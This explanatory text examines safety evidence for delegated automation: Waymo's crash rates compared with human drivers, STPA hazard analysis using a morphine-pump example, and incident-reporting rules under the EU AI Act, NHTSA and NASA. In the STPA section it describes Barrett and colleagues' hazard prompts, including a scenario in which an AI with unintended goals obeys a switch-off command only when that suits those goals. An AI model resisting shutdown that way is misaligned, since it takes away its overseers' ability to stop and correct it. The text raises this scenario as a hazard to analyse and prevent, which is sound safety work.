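Waymo did this analysis itself, although it published the data and based its methods on peer-reviewed papers. The serious-injury figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. Even if the 3 were partly luck, the true average is unlikely to be above 9, so the reduction is probably at least 85%. The count could be slightly low because Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report.

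For injuries of any kind, Waymo raised the figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be 74%.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

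In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three had to agree. They found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. The second figure is reassuring because Uber had feared that cautious cars would brake unnecessarily and cause such crashes.

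The results varied by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers. In Austin, it found 4% more crashes, but the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries in San Francisco, but it measures a different outcome over a different period from IIHS, and it adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The advantage over human drivers is clear overall, but its size depends considerably on how researchers measure it.

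The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and many of them were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out of the human figures, so the first limit does not make the comparison unfair, but the result does not apply to freeways. Waymo responds to the second limit that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injuries did, and airbags open whether or not a Waymo has passengers.

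Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics also suspect the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, because Waymo's cars are new and full of costly sensors, while the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. That suggests newer cars explain only a little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

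Koopman, the safety engineer, also warns that combined figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. For example, the delayed ambulance in San Francisco is not counted in any of Waymo's rates because it was not a crash.

Nobody can yet make a sound comparison of deaths, and Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles for one. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record without deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, none of them considered Waymo's fault. In two, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas, police said a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being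 hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Dallas death came after the June cut-off. Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But the national rate is a poor comparison because it counts the deaths once for all the vehicles involved, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that any of its cars is part of. For example, if two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles.

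Serious-injury crashes happen often enough to be used for testing new software. If human drivers have 0.21 of these crashes per million miles, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about a month.

### When refusing to delegate costs lives

In spring 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, and people drove the same miles instead, taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would lead to about four more serious-injury crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

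Driverless cars make the roads safer only if enough of their miles replace human-driven ones. Waymo argues that its service could increase the number of crashes only by raising the total distance driven by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. That calculation is wrong. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so injury crashes rise whenever fewer than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles that people would have driven. Every mile would add some risk if all its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, but if they would all have driven, Waymo could add more than four extra miles for each mile it replaced and still reduce injury crashes.

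A flaw shared by the whole fleet could also cancel the benefit. At Waymo's present crash rates, a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year prevents about 40 serious crashes a year. A disastrous flaw with a 1% chance of occurring each year would have to cause about 4,000 serious crashes to cancel that benefit. That is about one for every car Waymo now operates, and the company can stop them all. The risk of a rare disaster is therefore a weak reason to keep these cars off city streets, but it does justify maintaining a working way to stop the whole fleet.

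Such a calculation is hardly possible for other delegated decisions, such as VioGén's risk scores or Core-MG's bed rankings, because nobody has measured what would have happened without the program. Refusing to use a program could lead to deaths there too. An agency can find out more by running a new program in *shadow mode*, where nobody sees its recommendations, and later comparing them with what people decided and what happened. The program can't hurt anyone during such a trial, but the comparison can mislead because the staff's own decisions affect the outcomes, as intensive care did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

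### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Dangers show up in crash rates only after cars have been driven, but engineers can use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to look for them beforehand. STPA is based on STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control.

The four steps of STPA can be applied to a hypothetical program that controls a morphine pump. A nurse sets the maximum dose, the program starts and stops the pump, and a sensor on the patient's finger measures her blood oxygen.

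Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the patient's death or injury, and the main hazard is that she has more morphine in her body than she can tolerate and breathes too little. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The nurse instructs the program, the program commands the pump, the pump acts on the patient, and the sensor sends readings back to the program.

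In the third step they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For "run the pump", the four standard possibilities are:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The pump stays off while the patient is in severe pain |
| Given when it should not be | The pump runs while she is hardly breathing |
| Given at the wrong time | A second dose starts before the first has taken full effect |
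| Lasting too long or too short | The pump keeps running after the dose is complete |

The last step is to find scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. If the sensor has slipped off and the program is still using the last reading, the pump might run while the patient is hardly breathing. The pump might also run because a nurse has given her extra oxygen, which can keep her blood oxygen normal for a while even though her breathing has slowed. Every part works in the second scenario, so a search for broken parts would probably miss it.

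The analysts can then require the program to measure breathing directly, and the pump to stop unless it receives a fresh confirmation every minute. Stopping is a reasonable safe state because pain is less dangerous than inadequate breathing. But the new rule makes the failure in the first row of the table more likely, since a loose sensor would now leave the patient in pain, so the pump must also call the nurse when it stops.

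Barrett and colleagues extend the method with a table of prompts for systems that contain AI. Each prompt links a hazard and an unsafe command to a property of AI that could explain the command. In one scenario for the command to switch an AI off, the AI has goals its designers did not intend and obeys only when obeying does not interfere with those goals. Other prompts concern an AI that works much faster than its supervisors, or one so valuable that people have come to depend on it. Barrett and colleagues expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI act at very different speeds. They demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

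Their table covers people controlling a system that contains AI, but not AI that is itself the controller, such as the morphine program or a driverless car. A hospital could still use the table by treating its staff as the controller and the program as the thing they control. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their method with others, and they warn that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. An analyst also has to think of the extra oxygen before STPA can deal with it.

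### What counts as a reportable event

Incident reports can alert analysts to dangers they missed, but reporting rules differ widely. The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident and within 10 if someone has died.

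This duty applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, including programs that triage emergency patients and programs that help police assess who may become a victim of crime. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as triage and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The act does not cover military systems.

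In 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report a crash involving an automated vehicle if the automation was on within the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the automation was to blame. At first any physical contact could count as a crash, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Since June 2025 the reporting threshold has been closer to the one for human drivers.

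The wide definition produced many trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents. After removing those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation, they judged that people would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but in 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that Waymo has analysed, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

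Minor crashes can still help reveal faults, because a small bump may have the same cause as a fatal collision. They are less useful for measuring risk, since the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

The European rule has a different gap. A provider can report a death only if somebody connects it to the system, and a bad ranking may never produce a single identifiable incident. For example, no doctor could have found the liver score's error on cancer by looking at one death.

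Public databases have similar gaps. In April 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy counted 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 8 of which involved some malicious intent. By 2025 the database held about 1,000. The increase could mean that AI fails more often, that more people use it, or that more people report its failures. The database also does not record how many decisions went well.

Neither the European nor the American rule generally covers near misses. A driverless car that misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres has not crashed, and a dosing error that a nurse corrects has not led to harm. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, so they can be studied with less data. If a fleet had 100 near misses for every death, engineers could test a claim about near misses with 2.75 million miles of driving, compared with 275 million for a claim about deaths. They could use the result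 to estimate deaths only if the ratio stayed the same, and a new kind of failure could kill without causing any near misses first.

NASA has collected such reports from aviation since 1976 through a confidential system. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes, and the FAA generally does not penalise them for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, so they have less reason to stay silent. But people cannot report errors they do not notice. These errors are the main worry of Kasneci and Kasneci, who argue that plausible errors become part of normal work before anyone recognises them as dangerous.

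They propose that organisations also record what share of seriously wrong outputs someone corrects before acting on them. To calculate that share, a hospital also needs to know how many errors got through, which it could estimate by having independent doctors check a random sample of the program's accepted outputs. If staff corrected 80 wrong doses in a month, and a check of 500 of the 10,000 accepted doses found 1 more, the hospital would estimate about 20 missed errors and a catch rate of 80%. But with only one error in the sample, the true number missed could be close to zero or almost 100, so the hospital would have to check many more doses before relying on that rate.
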